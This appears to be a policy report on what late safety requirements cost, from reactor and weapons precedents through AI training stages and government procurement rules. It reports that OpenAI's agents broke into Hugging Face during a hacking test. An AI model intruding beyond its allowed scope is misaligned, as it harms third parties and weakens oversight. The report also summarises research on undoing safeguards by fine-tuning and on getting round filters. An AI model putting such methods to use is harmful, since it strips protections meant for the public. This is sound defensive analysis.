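
Power Magazine reported at the time that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had expected to complete its review of Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor design by December 2010. The Shaw Group, Westinghouse's construction partner, said it expected no delay, according to ENR's *AP1000 Reactor Design Issues Concern NRC*. The commission published its approval, the *AP1000 Design Certification Amendment* (2011), on 30 December 2011, about a year later than it had expected.

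The rule clearly caused some of the work behind the delay. Westinghouse had to carry out an aircraft impact assessment, which the commission inspected in autumn 2010. The commission then issued a notice of violation (*AP1000 Pressurized Water Reactor Design Aircraft Impact Assessment Inspection*, 2010). To the extent that the rule prompted the new wall, it also indirectly caused the dispute over ordinary loads and much repeated analysis. In April 2011 the commission's staff found that Westinghouse had not documented the combined effect of an earthquake and a temperature of minus 40 degrees. Westinghouse then found that it had analysed the roof tank by a different method from the one it had promised. It redid both calculations without having to change the design.

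The commission also singled out 15 technical changes unrelated to aircraft as important for safety, including a new coolant pump design and denser storage that raised the spent fuel pool's capacity from 619 assemblies to 889. Its advisers found an error in the cooling analysis for the design certified in 2006. After Westinghouse corrected this and other errors, the highest pressure it calculated for an accident rose from 57.8 to 59.2 pounds per square inch, just above the limit of 59. Westinghouse brought the figure back under the limit by counting the heat that existing steel gratings would absorb.

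The Fukushima accident in Japan came 15 days after the commission opened the amendment for public comment. It received more than 13,500 submissions, and most commenters wanted some kind of delay. The commission refused to extend the comment period but considered submissions that arrived up to seven weeks late.

The rule therefore created identifiable work, but no definite number of months of delay can be attributed to it. Without the rule, the commission would still have had to review the 15 other changes and deal with the pressure error. But Westinghouse would probably have avoided the objections of October 2009 if it had kept the old concrete wall.

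The delay also affected companies outside the dispute, because seven licence applications, covering 14 reactors, relied on the amended design. AP1000 plants later had much larger problems during construction, but those came after the approval and need a separate explanation. The case also can't show what renegotiation costs, because the government was Westinghouse's regulator, not its customer.

### Weapons programmes that changed their requirements

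*Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs*, a 2008 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), covered 72 defence programmes. According to the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body quoted in Defense Industry Daily, the report found that 63% of the programmes had changed requirements after development began. Costs rose by 72% in those programmes and by 11% in the rest. The association had an interest in highlighting this finding, since it puts the blame on the government as the customer. GAO also drew attention to overlapping design and production, short terms for programme managers, gaps in staff skills and poor management of software.

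The evidence on delay is less precise. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, from 2009, examined 47 programmes in detail and found that those with stable requirements had, on average, smaller cost increases and shorter delays. Programmes that did detailed engineering early also did better. Well-run programmes are likely to have both early engineering and stable requirements, so stable requirements may not be the only reason for the shorter delays. Across the Pentagon's portfolio that year, the average programme was 22 months late in delivering a first usable capability.

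The government usually pays for these changes. GAO notes that if the government changes a requirement after work has begun, it must cover any resulting increase in the contractor's costs, even under a fixed-price contract. The largest overruns came under contracts that reimbursed costs. By 2007 the Pentagon expected to pay Lockheed Martin and Boeing nearly $13 billion more than their initial prices for the Joint Strike Fighter aircraft and the Army's Future Combat Systems. Future Combat Systems began under an "other transaction" agreement, the type the Pentagon used for its July 2025 AI awards, and moved to a conventional contract in 2005.

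Differences other than changed requirements, such as the use of unproven technology, could explain much of the gap between 72% and 11%. In the 2008 assessment, research and development costs grew 44% more in programmes that started with immature technologies than in those that started with mature ones. When a technology fails, officials may have to change the requirement that depended on it. The change is then a result of the problem rather than its cause, and if officials relaxed the requirement, the change may even have saved money.

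Many programmes had also begun development before anyone had properly worked out what they needed. Only 10% of those in the 2008 assessment had completed a preliminary design review before committing to development. In its 2011 assessment, GAO found that most programmes held their system requirements review about 18 months after development began. Some of the requirement changes GAO counted were probably the first serious attempts to write those requirements. The programme to modernise the C-130 aircraft's electronics underestimated the wiring and brackets it needed by 400% because of poor early analysis.

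Programme length can also make requirement changes and cost overruns appear together when neither causes the other. If each year brought a 10% chance of a changed requirement, a five-year programme would have a 41% chance of at least one change, and a twelve-year programme a 72% chance. Even if those changes cost nothing, the longer programme would have more time for costs to rise for other reasons. The Joint Strike Fighter and Future Combat Systems both had planned development periods of 12 years.

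Ambitious requirements can produce the same pattern. GAO later found that programmes with modest requirements and early, detailed engineering had better results. Its example was the first version of the Small Diameter Bomb, which kept to its cost and schedule estimates. The programme adapted an existing design and used mature technology, so less could go wrong and it presumably had fewer reasons to change its plans.

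The measure of cost adds some doubt too, because a programme's total cost depends partly on how many weapons the military decides to buy. In a 2011 report on cost overruns, GAO suggested tracking research and development costs, which do not change with the quantity. The trade association referred only to "cost increases" and did not specify a measure.

A changed requirement is therefore a good warning that a programme is in trouble, but an official can't use the comparison to estimate what one more safety requirement would cost. The comparison also doesn't justify freezing requirements at the start, because GAO warned in 2025 that new programmes could get locked into rigid requirements that cause delay.

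### Measuring the cost of a change from highway bids

When a highway department changes its plans after awarding a contract, it pays the contractor for the extra work. The contractor may also have to reschedule crews and argue about the price. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari and colleagues set out to measure the cost of adapting a contract separately from the cost of the extra work.

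These costs don't appear on invoices, so the economists inferred them from bids. Their method works only if firms can foresee, at least roughly, which plans will need changes. Suppose a firm expects a change that will bring in $100,000 and require $80,000 of extra work. If adapting the contract cost nothing, the firm would make $20,000, and competition would push it to lower its bid by about that much. If the firm instead bids $30,000 higher because of the expected change, it must expect the disruption and haggling to cost it $50,000.

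Bajari and colleagues first ran regressions, which suggested that bidders respond to gaps in the plans. They then fitted a model of the auction to the bids to compare adaptation costs with bidders' profit margins. In the version published in 2014, adaptation costs were 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. In an earlier draft, they found that the distortions from firms' private information and local market power were much smaller.

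On the benefits office's $50 million contract, the published range works out to $3.75 million to $7 million, roughly what the $4 million safeguard would have cost at the start. Firms allow for expected changes when they bid, so the office would pay part of this even if it changed nothing. An office with a record of clear requirements and quick, fair decisions on changes should therefore attract lower bids.

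The estimate depends on the model correctly describing how firms bid. If firms add a margin only because they dislike uncertainty, the method could count that margin as a cost of adapting the contract. But the study separates the cost of adaptation from the cost of the work itself, which GAO's comparison does not.

### Does a software fix cost more when it comes late?

Software engineers have long argued about whether errors become more expensive to fix as a project goes on. Stecklein and colleagues estimated the increase for NASA's Johnson Space Center in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (2004). Their unit was the cost of fixing a requirements error found while engineers are still writing the requirements.

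| When engineers find the error | Cost of fixing it |
|---|---|
| While writing requirements | 1 |
| Design | 3 to 8 |
| Manufacturing or building | 7 to 16 |
| Integration and testing | 21 to 78 |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 |

The estimates come from three methods: building up costs from the bottom, breaking down a total cost, and working from the top down on a hypothetical project. All three assume a hardware and software system comparable to a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. Even for systems like these, the highest estimate for the operating phase is more than 50 times the lowest, so the table is more useful for showing that costs rise in later phases than for estimating by how much.

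In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the common belief that issues take more effort to resolve if they linger into a later phase than if engineers deal with them soon after introducing them. They examined 171 software projects from around the world, carried out between 2006 and 2014, in what they believed was the largest study of the subject so far. They found no consistent or substantial difference, and concluded that methods which promise to catch problems sooner do not have a guaranteed return.

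Both findings can be true, partly because the studies measured different things. The NASA team estimated the cost of requirements errors in systems that include hardware. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort people spent on issues in software projects, and many such issues are small. Suppose an engineer needs a day to correct a fault in an office's web form. If automatic tests run overnight and every user gets the new version the next morning, the correction takes about a day whether it comes in the first month or the twentieth. Correcting an equally simple fault in a satellite might mean repeating months of tests, and after launch nobody can reach the hardware.

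A comparison of typical fix times can also miss a few issues that take much longer to fix late. Imagine a project with 100 issues. Ninety-five take one hour each to fix at any time, and the other five take 10 hours each if fixed early or 200 hours each if fixed late. Fixing everything takes 145 hours early and 1,095 hours late, yet the typical issue takes one hour either way. Menzies and colleagues did not report such a pattern, but their result does not rule it out, since they denied only that the effect is constant across all projects.

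A missing safety requirement is more like the errors in the NASA study than like an ordinary bug, because developers may have built much of the system on the assumption that it wasn't needed. The benefits office's assistant, however, is more like the projects that Menzies and colleagues studied than like a spacecraft. To estimate the cost of a late requirement, officials should ask how much of the existing system depends on the part that has to change, rather than rely on the date alone. The commission reasoned similarly when it exempted partly built reactors, because changing a wall on a drawing costs less than replacing one that has been built.

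### What carries over to AI

A late requirement for an AI system can bring all five kinds of cost, but in different proportions. Redesign might be cheap if the developer can meet the requirement by adding a filter around the model, and very expensive if it has to train another model. Most of the waste would be computing time and engineers' labour rather than materials such as concrete and steel.

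Repeated testing could account for a larger share of the cost with an AI model than with ordinary software. Further training to correct one behaviour can change a model's answers on unrelated subjects, so testers can't safely test only the behaviour the developer meant to change. Delay also adds costs beyond wages, because a model loses value as competitors release better ones.

The cost of renegotiation depends on whether the government can still switch to another developer. In July 2025 the Pentagon had agreements with four frontier developers, which gave it some protection against hold-up. An office loses that protection once it depends on one company's model.

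These multipliers do not carry over to AI contracts. The 72% and 11% do not show cause and effect even for weapons, the figure of 1,500 is for spacecraft in operation, and the highway estimate comes from competitive bidding for routine work. The contracting office would do better to collect figures from its own programme. Before award, it could ask each bidder to price two or three plausible late requirements at successive stages of the work, with separate figures for redesign, discarded work, testing and waiting. Bidders might quote low to win or high to discourage changes, but the office could compare their quotes. After award, it could compare the winner's estimates with the actual cost of the first change and correct the remaining estimates.

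## What can still be changed at each stage of building an AI model

To price a late requirement, bidders have to work out which finished work it would undo. For an AI model, this depends mostly on whether the requirement concerns the model's weights or the software around the model. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. What a model learns about a subject is spread across many weights, so engineers can't delete it like a file. They can train the model further or retrain from an earlier saved copy. The software around the model is ordinary code, which they can usually change while the model is in use.

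### Filtering the pretraining data

The earliest safeguard is to leave dangerous material out of the text the model learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They wanted to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and they measured success with harmless questions on related subjects. Their filter dropped any document containing at least two words from a list that included "pathogen". This removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. For the final stage, they also tried sending the flagged documents to a small classifier (a model that sorts text), which put nearly half of them back.

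The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions and no worse on unrelated subjects. The researchers then attacked them by fine-tuning on the kind of biology papers the filter had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the best of those later safeguards but did not weaken the effect of filtering.

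O'Brien and colleagues estimate that running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing operations used in training. Its share of machine time may have been higher. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, a common type of AI chip, or about 2,900 chip-hours if nobody else was using them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), who built on one of these models in *Alignment Pretraining*, estimate that a full training run of this size takes about 20,000 chip-hours. At $4 per chip-hour, filtering before training would cost at most about $12,000. A developer that had to add the filter afterwards would also need to pay about $80,000 to retrain the model, and retraining a frontier model would cost far more.

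Researchers disagree about how durable the filter is. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attacker could reverse O'Brien's filter for less than $100 of computing if a suitable set of texts was available. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker little, but they think the texts would be the obstacle. They note that the dataset they used for their attacks, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to create.

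Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on data that is easy to get. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on protein sequences instead of sentences, and left out proteins from viruses. Filtering reduced the models' performance on viral proteins, especially in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which anyone can download from public databases, restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of chip time in the most expensive case. Filtering should therefore last longest when the missing knowledge is hard to find elsewhere.

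More precise filters may work better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents from the training text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. On medical text, the largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were removed. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with training that actively pushed a one-billion-parameter model away from medical knowledge during pretraining. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Both methods have to be applied before or during pretraining.

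Filtering, however precise, also can't stop a model from using information it is given after training. O'Brien's filtered models could answer the biology questions when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. A filtered model with a search tool may therefore recover much of what the filter removed.

Developers also have a commercial reason to resist broad filters. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which examines filters for quality rather than safety, argues that filters that help small models may stop helping as developers use more computing power. A frontier developer that wants as much text as possible might object to losing 8% of its documents.

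### Rewriting the data

Removing bad examples from training data can backfire when a requirement concerns how a model behaves, such as declining to help with fraud. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and tried several ways of handling the harmful text when training models of 1.7 billion parameters. They had another model rewrite moderately harmful passages with explanations of the harm, and turn the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request. They also produced short moral lessons from this material and inserted a warning tag into the harmful text they kept.

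All the models then went through ordinary safety training and afterwards refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school maths problems unrelated to safety.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten passages | 33.6% |
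| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags, used to steer the model's answers | 8.4% |

The model that had read only the safest text did worst, perhaps because it had never learned to recognize a harmful request. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the researchers introduced the warning tags only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when they used the tags from pretraining onward.

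Rewriting text takes more computation than deleting it. By the usual rules of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and generating text takes two. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens therefore takes about 6.1 × 10²¹ operations. Maini and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to write about 100 billion tokens, which adds roughly 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, or about a quarter more, not counting the computation needed to score the original text. That share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the rewriting would take the same amount of computation.

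Later tests of Maini's models gave mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked one of the models with strings of characters computed to break its safeguards. It complied unsafely 24% of the time on one set of requests, compared with 36% for a standard model, but did worse than the standard model on another set (25% compared with 21%).

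*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that Maini's model kept its refusals better through maths fine-tuning. But it found the model much weaker at general tasks, whereas Maini and colleagues had reported no loss on standard benchmarks. Shang and colleagues then used the model as a teacher to correct the answers of models with ordinary pretraining. After maths fine-tuning, the success rate of attacks on a pupil the same size as the teacher rose by 5 percentage points, compared with 11.6 points for a model with ordinary safety training. The pupil averaged 48% on general benchmarks, and the teacher 27%. The method also improved models of up to 8 billion parameters. If it works at larger sizes, a developer could add some of the benefit of safer pretraining to a finished model.

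Filtering training data works for weapons biology but not for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model learns a precise fact from a small number of documents, which can be removed, but can pick up a tendency, such as going along with harmful requests, from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, but it gives officials a reasonable way to sort requirements. They should decide before pretraining what a model must not know, and they have longer to decide how it should behave.

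### How late can rewriting start?

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using the rewritten passages, refusals and warning tags from Maini's project. One model received this material from the beginning, one after 20% of the tokens and one after 60%. The last two trained only on safe text until then, and a comparison model trained only on safe text throughout. The researchers ran the comparison with and without the warning tags, and tested the models straight after pretraining, after ordinary safety training, and after maths fine-tuning.

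The best starting point depended on decoding, the procedure that picks each next token when the model answers. In ordinary decoding, the model picks at random from the most likely tokens, choosing more likely ones more often. When models were decoded this way, starting after 20% or 60% often produced the safest ones. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe straight after pretraining. Safety held up best after maths fine-tuning with a start at around 20%.

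The team's safety-aware decoding keeps several possible answers going and repeatedly discards the half that seem most likely to lead to a warning tag. With this procedure, starting at the very beginning gave the safest models at all three points. The researchers attribute this to the model having longer to connect the tag with harmful text. The exception was attacks that used computed strings of characters, where safety-aware decoding worked much better in models that had started at 20% or 60%. Under ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to these attacks.

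These results come from the February 2026 revision. The abstract of the first version, from January, claimed a simpler advantage for early starts.

Starting early did not seem to make the models less capable. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the earliest start and 35.6% for the start at 60%. Under ordinary decoding, the models that started early also refused slightly fewer harmless requests. The effect of timing is harder to isolate because models that start later are trained on less of the safety material. Sam and colleagues reply that more of this material did not consistently produce a safer model.

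This does not justify waiting until pretraining is 60% complete to set a requirement. The researchers trained every model on filtered or rewritten text from the first token and planned each switch in advance. If a government added the requirement midway, the model would move from ordinary web text to safer material, a change the researchers did not test.

The models were also very small, and the best of them solved only 7.4% of the school maths problems in one benchmark. Models this weak have few dangerous abilities, so they can't show whether a training schedule limits such abilities. They also can't show whether the benefit would last through long reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for completing tasks. The percentages may not apply to larger models either, because 20% meant 120 billion tokens in this experiment, and nobody knows whether a larger model would need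 the same share of its training or the same amount of text.

### Changing only the end of pretraining

Developers often finish pretraining with a shorter stage on better text, called midtraining. Tice and colleagues used this stage to test a cheaper way of influencing behaviour in models of 6.9 billion parameters. They added invented articles and stories about AI systems acting well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the training text. They asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The standard model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra text did so 9% of the time. A model trained on text with most discussion of AI filtered out chose it 31% of the time. After the standard model and the one with the extra text received the same post-training, they chose the bad action 34% and 9% of the time, respectively.

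Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the text only during the last tenth of this training. Redoing that tenth would take about 2,000 chip-hours, compared with 20,000 for all of it. Across the experiments, the extra text lowered scores on general benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points.

The benefit may not survive later training in a real project, though. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later could override what a model had learned at this stage. Its main experiments used one fairly simple setting and few repeated runs, so the problem could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

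Midtraining, the last part of pretraining, could matter for agreements like those the Pentagon made in July 2025 with companies that had already built their base models. Officials could have asked a company to repeat midtraining rather than build a whole new model. The company might still have refused, because it would then have had to maintain a separate version for the government.

### Post-training

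Most requirements about refusals can wait until post-training, because changing them then doesn't require repeating pretraining. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Beam's developer trained one copy of the pretrained model for ability and another for safety, then trained a final model to learn from both. The developer could probably change what Beam refuses by retraining only the safety copy and repeating the final step.

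But refusals are easy to remove. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research, reports that fine-tuning on a small number of hostile examples can greatly weaken refusals, and so can fine-tuning on apparently harmless material. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. Image models can have a similar problem. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an image model on only safe pictures raised its rate of unsafe images from 17% to 25%, even though its pretraining data had been filtered.

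This matters to any government that pays for a version adapted to its own data, because the adaptation is itself fine-tuning. Suppose the benefits office tests the general model, approves its refusals and then has the developer fine-tune it on ten years of letters to claimants. Claimants would then be using a different model from the one the office tested, so the office needs to run the refusal tests again after the last round of training and after each update.

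A model fine-tuned on those letters may also memorize private details in them. The developer can easily remove names and case numbers before fine-tuning. If the office asks for their removal only afterwards, the safest remedy is to discard the adapted model and fine-tune the earlier copy again on the cleaned letters.

Choices about pretraining data can also make refusals harder to teach. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the model whose pretraining data had medical tokens removed learned to do so better than an unfiltered model. The model whose data had whole documents removed also refused many ordinary requests. Officials who require a filter should therefore ask the developer to check that the filtered model can still learn to refuse.

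### Filters around the model, tools and access

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can use a separate classifier to filter each request and answer. It can add this filter after launch without changing the model's weights. Rathi and Radford warn that people still find easy ways around such filters, but the developer can update them when that happens. The main ongoing drawback is false alarms. If the benefits assistant receives 10,000 messages a day and the filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, the claimants who sent those 100 messages need another way to get help.

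Limits on tools and access hold even when the model misbehaves. If the assistant has no permission to change a bank account, a trick message can't make it change one. Engineers can withdraw a permission in minutes if they built the system with separate permissions, but using one powerful login for everything causes the same trouble as the shared database. Officials should therefore ask for separate permissions before engineers connect the assistant to other systems, even if they haven't decided what to allow.

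Access limits can also support a data filter. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave risky knowledge out of its model and keep it in a separate database for trusted users only. A biodefence laboratory could then use the same model as everyone else, along with the database.

All these controls depend on the developer keeping the weights private. If it publishes them, users can run the model without its filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that users can disable refusals, monitoring and intervention in such models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that testers get full access to the weights before release and try to break the safeguards by fine-tuning. Nobody can recall the copies after release, so a requirement for these tests has to be in place before then.

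### Protecting the weights

Stealing a model has much the same effect as publishing it, except that the developer may not notice. The thief can drop the outside filters at once and remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Training-data filtering would be harder to undo, though Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with the right texts could do so for perhaps only $100.

Security requirements need to apply before the developer saves the first copy of the model's weights worth stealing, which happens during pretraining. They include limits on who can copy the weights, separate networks for training, and records of every access. A developer that lacks these protections should still add them later, but they won't secure copies that have already been taken, and the developer may have to interrupt training while it moves work to safer machines.

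OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 show how new security conditions can interrupt work already under way. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 7 August, OpenAI paused any internal work on its unreleased Astra model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run did not resume until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

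OpenAI imposed these conditions itself and didn't publish what they cost, so nobody can use the episode to estimate the cost of a similar government order. The main loss from such pauses is probably idle time, because stronger controls on where a model trains don't alter its weights and engineers can usually continue from the last saved copy. A requirement to remove knowledge from the model could have forced them to discard that copy.

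### The latest cheap stage for each requirement

In the table below, "experiment" means researchers have tested the timing or durability of the safeguard, always on models of at most 8 billion parameters. "Judgement" means the entry follows from how engineers build these systems. Every entry in the third column is judgement, because none of the experiments measured the cost of a late change in a real contract.

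| Requirement | Latest stage at which it is cheap to add | What must be redone after that | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model must lack specified dangerous knowledge | Data selection | Pretraining and everything after it | Experiment (O'Brien and colleagues; Rathi and Radford) |
| Pretraining must include rewritten harmful text and refusals | Data selection; the material itself can start 20% to 60% of the way through if the earlier text is safe and decoding is ordinary | Pretraining from the planned starting point, then post-training | Experiment (Sam and colleagues), 1.7 billion parameters only |
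| Pretraining must include warning tags for safety-aware decoding | Data selection, with tags from the first token | Pretraining and everything after it | Experiment (Sam and colleagues), 1.7 billion parameters only |
| Training must include examples of AI systems acting well | Before the last tenth of pretraining | That last tenth, post-training and tests | Experiment (Tice and colleagues), with doubts about durability |
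| The model must refuse specified requests | Post-training, before final tests | Safety training and all behaviour tests | Judgement on timing; experiments show that refusals wear off |
| The model must not memorize private records | Before fine-tuning on those records | Fine-tuning from an earlier copy, then tests | Judgement |
| A filter must check requests and answers | Before launch, or later if the developer hosts the model | Tests of the filter and of false alarms | Judgement |
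| The system must limit tools and access to records | Before engineers connect the model to other systems | Those connections and their security tests | Judgement |
| The developer must protect the weights from theft | Before the first valuable copy exists | Security work, possibly with a pause in training; stolen copies stay stolen | Judgement |
| Published weights must withstand tampering | Data selection for the safeguards, and before release for the tests | Possibly pretraining; after release, nothing can recall the copies | Experiment on the safeguards; judgement on release |

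## Applying the procurement rules that already exist

By late 2026, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all had rules on how public bodies buy AI, and some of those rules set deadlines for putting requirements in place. Most of the rules bind officials, who must then write the duties into their contracts, so a developer may have no obligations until it signs one.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells agencies by memorandum what their AI contracts must contain. The General Services Administration (GSA) writes standard terms for the contracts it runs on behalf of other agencies. The Defense Department instructs its own buyers, sometimes on orders from Congress. Some of these rules cover subjects other than safety, such as neutrality (whether a model's answers are politically slanted), data (who owns and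 handles government information) and the supply chain (where the parts of a system come from).

| Rule | Whom it binds | Main subjects | When it applies | Proof it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies, except for intelligence bodies and national security systems | Safety, data | Solicitations from 30 September 2025, and renewals after that date | Tests on the agency's own data, or closely watched vendor tests |
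| OMB memorandum M-26-04 | Federal agencies buying large language models, except for national security systems | Neutrality | Solicitations and orders after 11 December 2025; older contracts before an option to extend | The vendor's documents |
| Defense Department guidance, October 2026 | Defence buyers | Neutrality | Solicitation, award and performance | The vendor's documents and its answers to notices |
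| 2026 defence authorisation act, section 1513 | The Defense Department, then its AI contractors | Security, supply chain | When the department puts the terms into contracts | For the department to decide |
| GSA clause | Companies selling language models through GSA contracts | Data, supply chain, some safety | Solicitations from 19 October 2026 | Attestations, certificates and audits, besides the government's own tests |
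| EU model clauses | Buyers and suppliers that adopt them | Safety, data | From signature, with most duties due by delivery | Technical documents and audits |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk systems | Safety, data | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | A conformity assessment, often by the provider itself |
| UK defence rules, JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence, and suppliers through their contracts | Safety, ethics | Throughout a system's life | Recorded risk assessments and test evidence |

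A national security system is roughly one used for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. Payroll and personnel systems usually do not count, even at the Pentagon.

### M-25-22: tests that the vendor has not seen

OMB issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22; Vought, 2025) on 3 April 2025. The memo exempts most research and any AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work. It also exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as a word processor that suggests spellings. To decide whether a product qualifies for this exemption, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that people use mainly for its AI would probably fall under the rules.

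Before the agency issues a solicitation, the document that invites bids, officials from several fields draw up a first list of risks. They also judge, as far as practicable, whether the system is likely to be "high-impact", meaning that its output is the main basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to public programmes. A benefits assistant that only explains the rules might not be high-impact, but one whose output decides who receives a benefit would be. The agency should disclose a high-impact use in the solicitation where practicable, so that bidders can price the paperwork and controls. Before awarding the contract, it must test what they offer "to the greatest extent practicable".

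The contract must then let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must define its own test data, which must resemble real use and be hidden from the vendor. This addresses one weakness in the benefits office's requirement, because a developer cannot tune its assistant to 1,000 scripts it has never read. The agency may instead let the vendor run the tests, but it must then watch closely and obtain results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

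Vought did not set passing scores. He suggested that an agency and its vendor negotiate a plan for monitoring quality, partly because it is hard to define good measures before a solicitation. The right to test is therefore fixed when the contract is awarded, but the two sides can agree on passing scores later. Vought did not specify what happens if they never do.

The terms on updates are weaker. Agencies are only encouraged to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor return to the old version if it fails, and they need only consider asking for notice of new features. The previous memorandum, M-24-18 of September 2024, directed officials to make contractors give notice of new AI components and get the agency's acceptance before adding them, according to Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024). This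 loosening matters because after an update, a model may stop refusing requests that it refused when the agency approved it.

M-24-18 covered solicitations from 23 March 2025, but OMB rescinded it 11 days later. M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memo's own date. The Pentagon signed its agreements with the four frontier developers in July 2025, after the rescission and before M-25-22's start date. Older contracts come under M-25-22 when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them.

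### M-26-04: neutrality terms and the renewal date

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which OMB put into effect on 11 December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. The memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), told agencies to put two principles into contracts for large language models, which are models that answer prompts in ordinary language. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should give accurate answers and admit uncertainty where information is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means that a developer must not deliberately build partisan judgements into answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

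The truth-seeking principle overlaps with safety. If the benefits assistant wrongly turns away people with unusual cases, its maker might breach that principle even though no safety requirement covers the fault. Political neutrality has little to do with that kind of harm. Officials who need protection against leaks, theft or dangerous abilities will not get it from M-26-04.

The proof is mostly paper. Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

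- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency may ask for further information where the use seems to call for it, including the model's hidden instructions, the filters on its output, bias test results, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. But it should avoid forcing vendors to reveal sensitive technical data such as model weights. The list does not require the agency to run any tests. A system card can still help with safety, because it may describe dangers the agency had not considered.

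Many agencies buy models through resellers or companies that build them into other products. Vought acknowledged that these sellers often know less than the developer and depend on its cooperation. He told agencies to take this into account, so officials can accept less evidence from these sellers than from a developer.

Agencies should state that the terms are material to eligibility and payment. This supports termination if a vendor refuses to correct a breach, and is also relevant to the penalties for false statements.

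Under the memorandum, agencies "must" include the terms in new contracts and "should, to the extent practicable" add them to existing ones before exercising an option to extend. Suppose the benefits office signed a one-year contract in November 2025, with options for four more years. It should add the terms before it takes up the first option in November 2026. If the developer refuses, the office can let the contract lapse, and the developer loses the next year's income. The government therefore regains some of the bargaining power it had before award, but only if the office can manage without the developer. A dependent office could cite "to the extent practicable" as a reason to extend on the old terms.

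Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) set out mandatory terms for its contracting officers in May, which also cover the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons. The Defense Department issued its guidance in October. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise, so a five-year contract signed today could outlast the policy behind some of its terms.

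### Defence: 15 business days to answer, and a security framework to come

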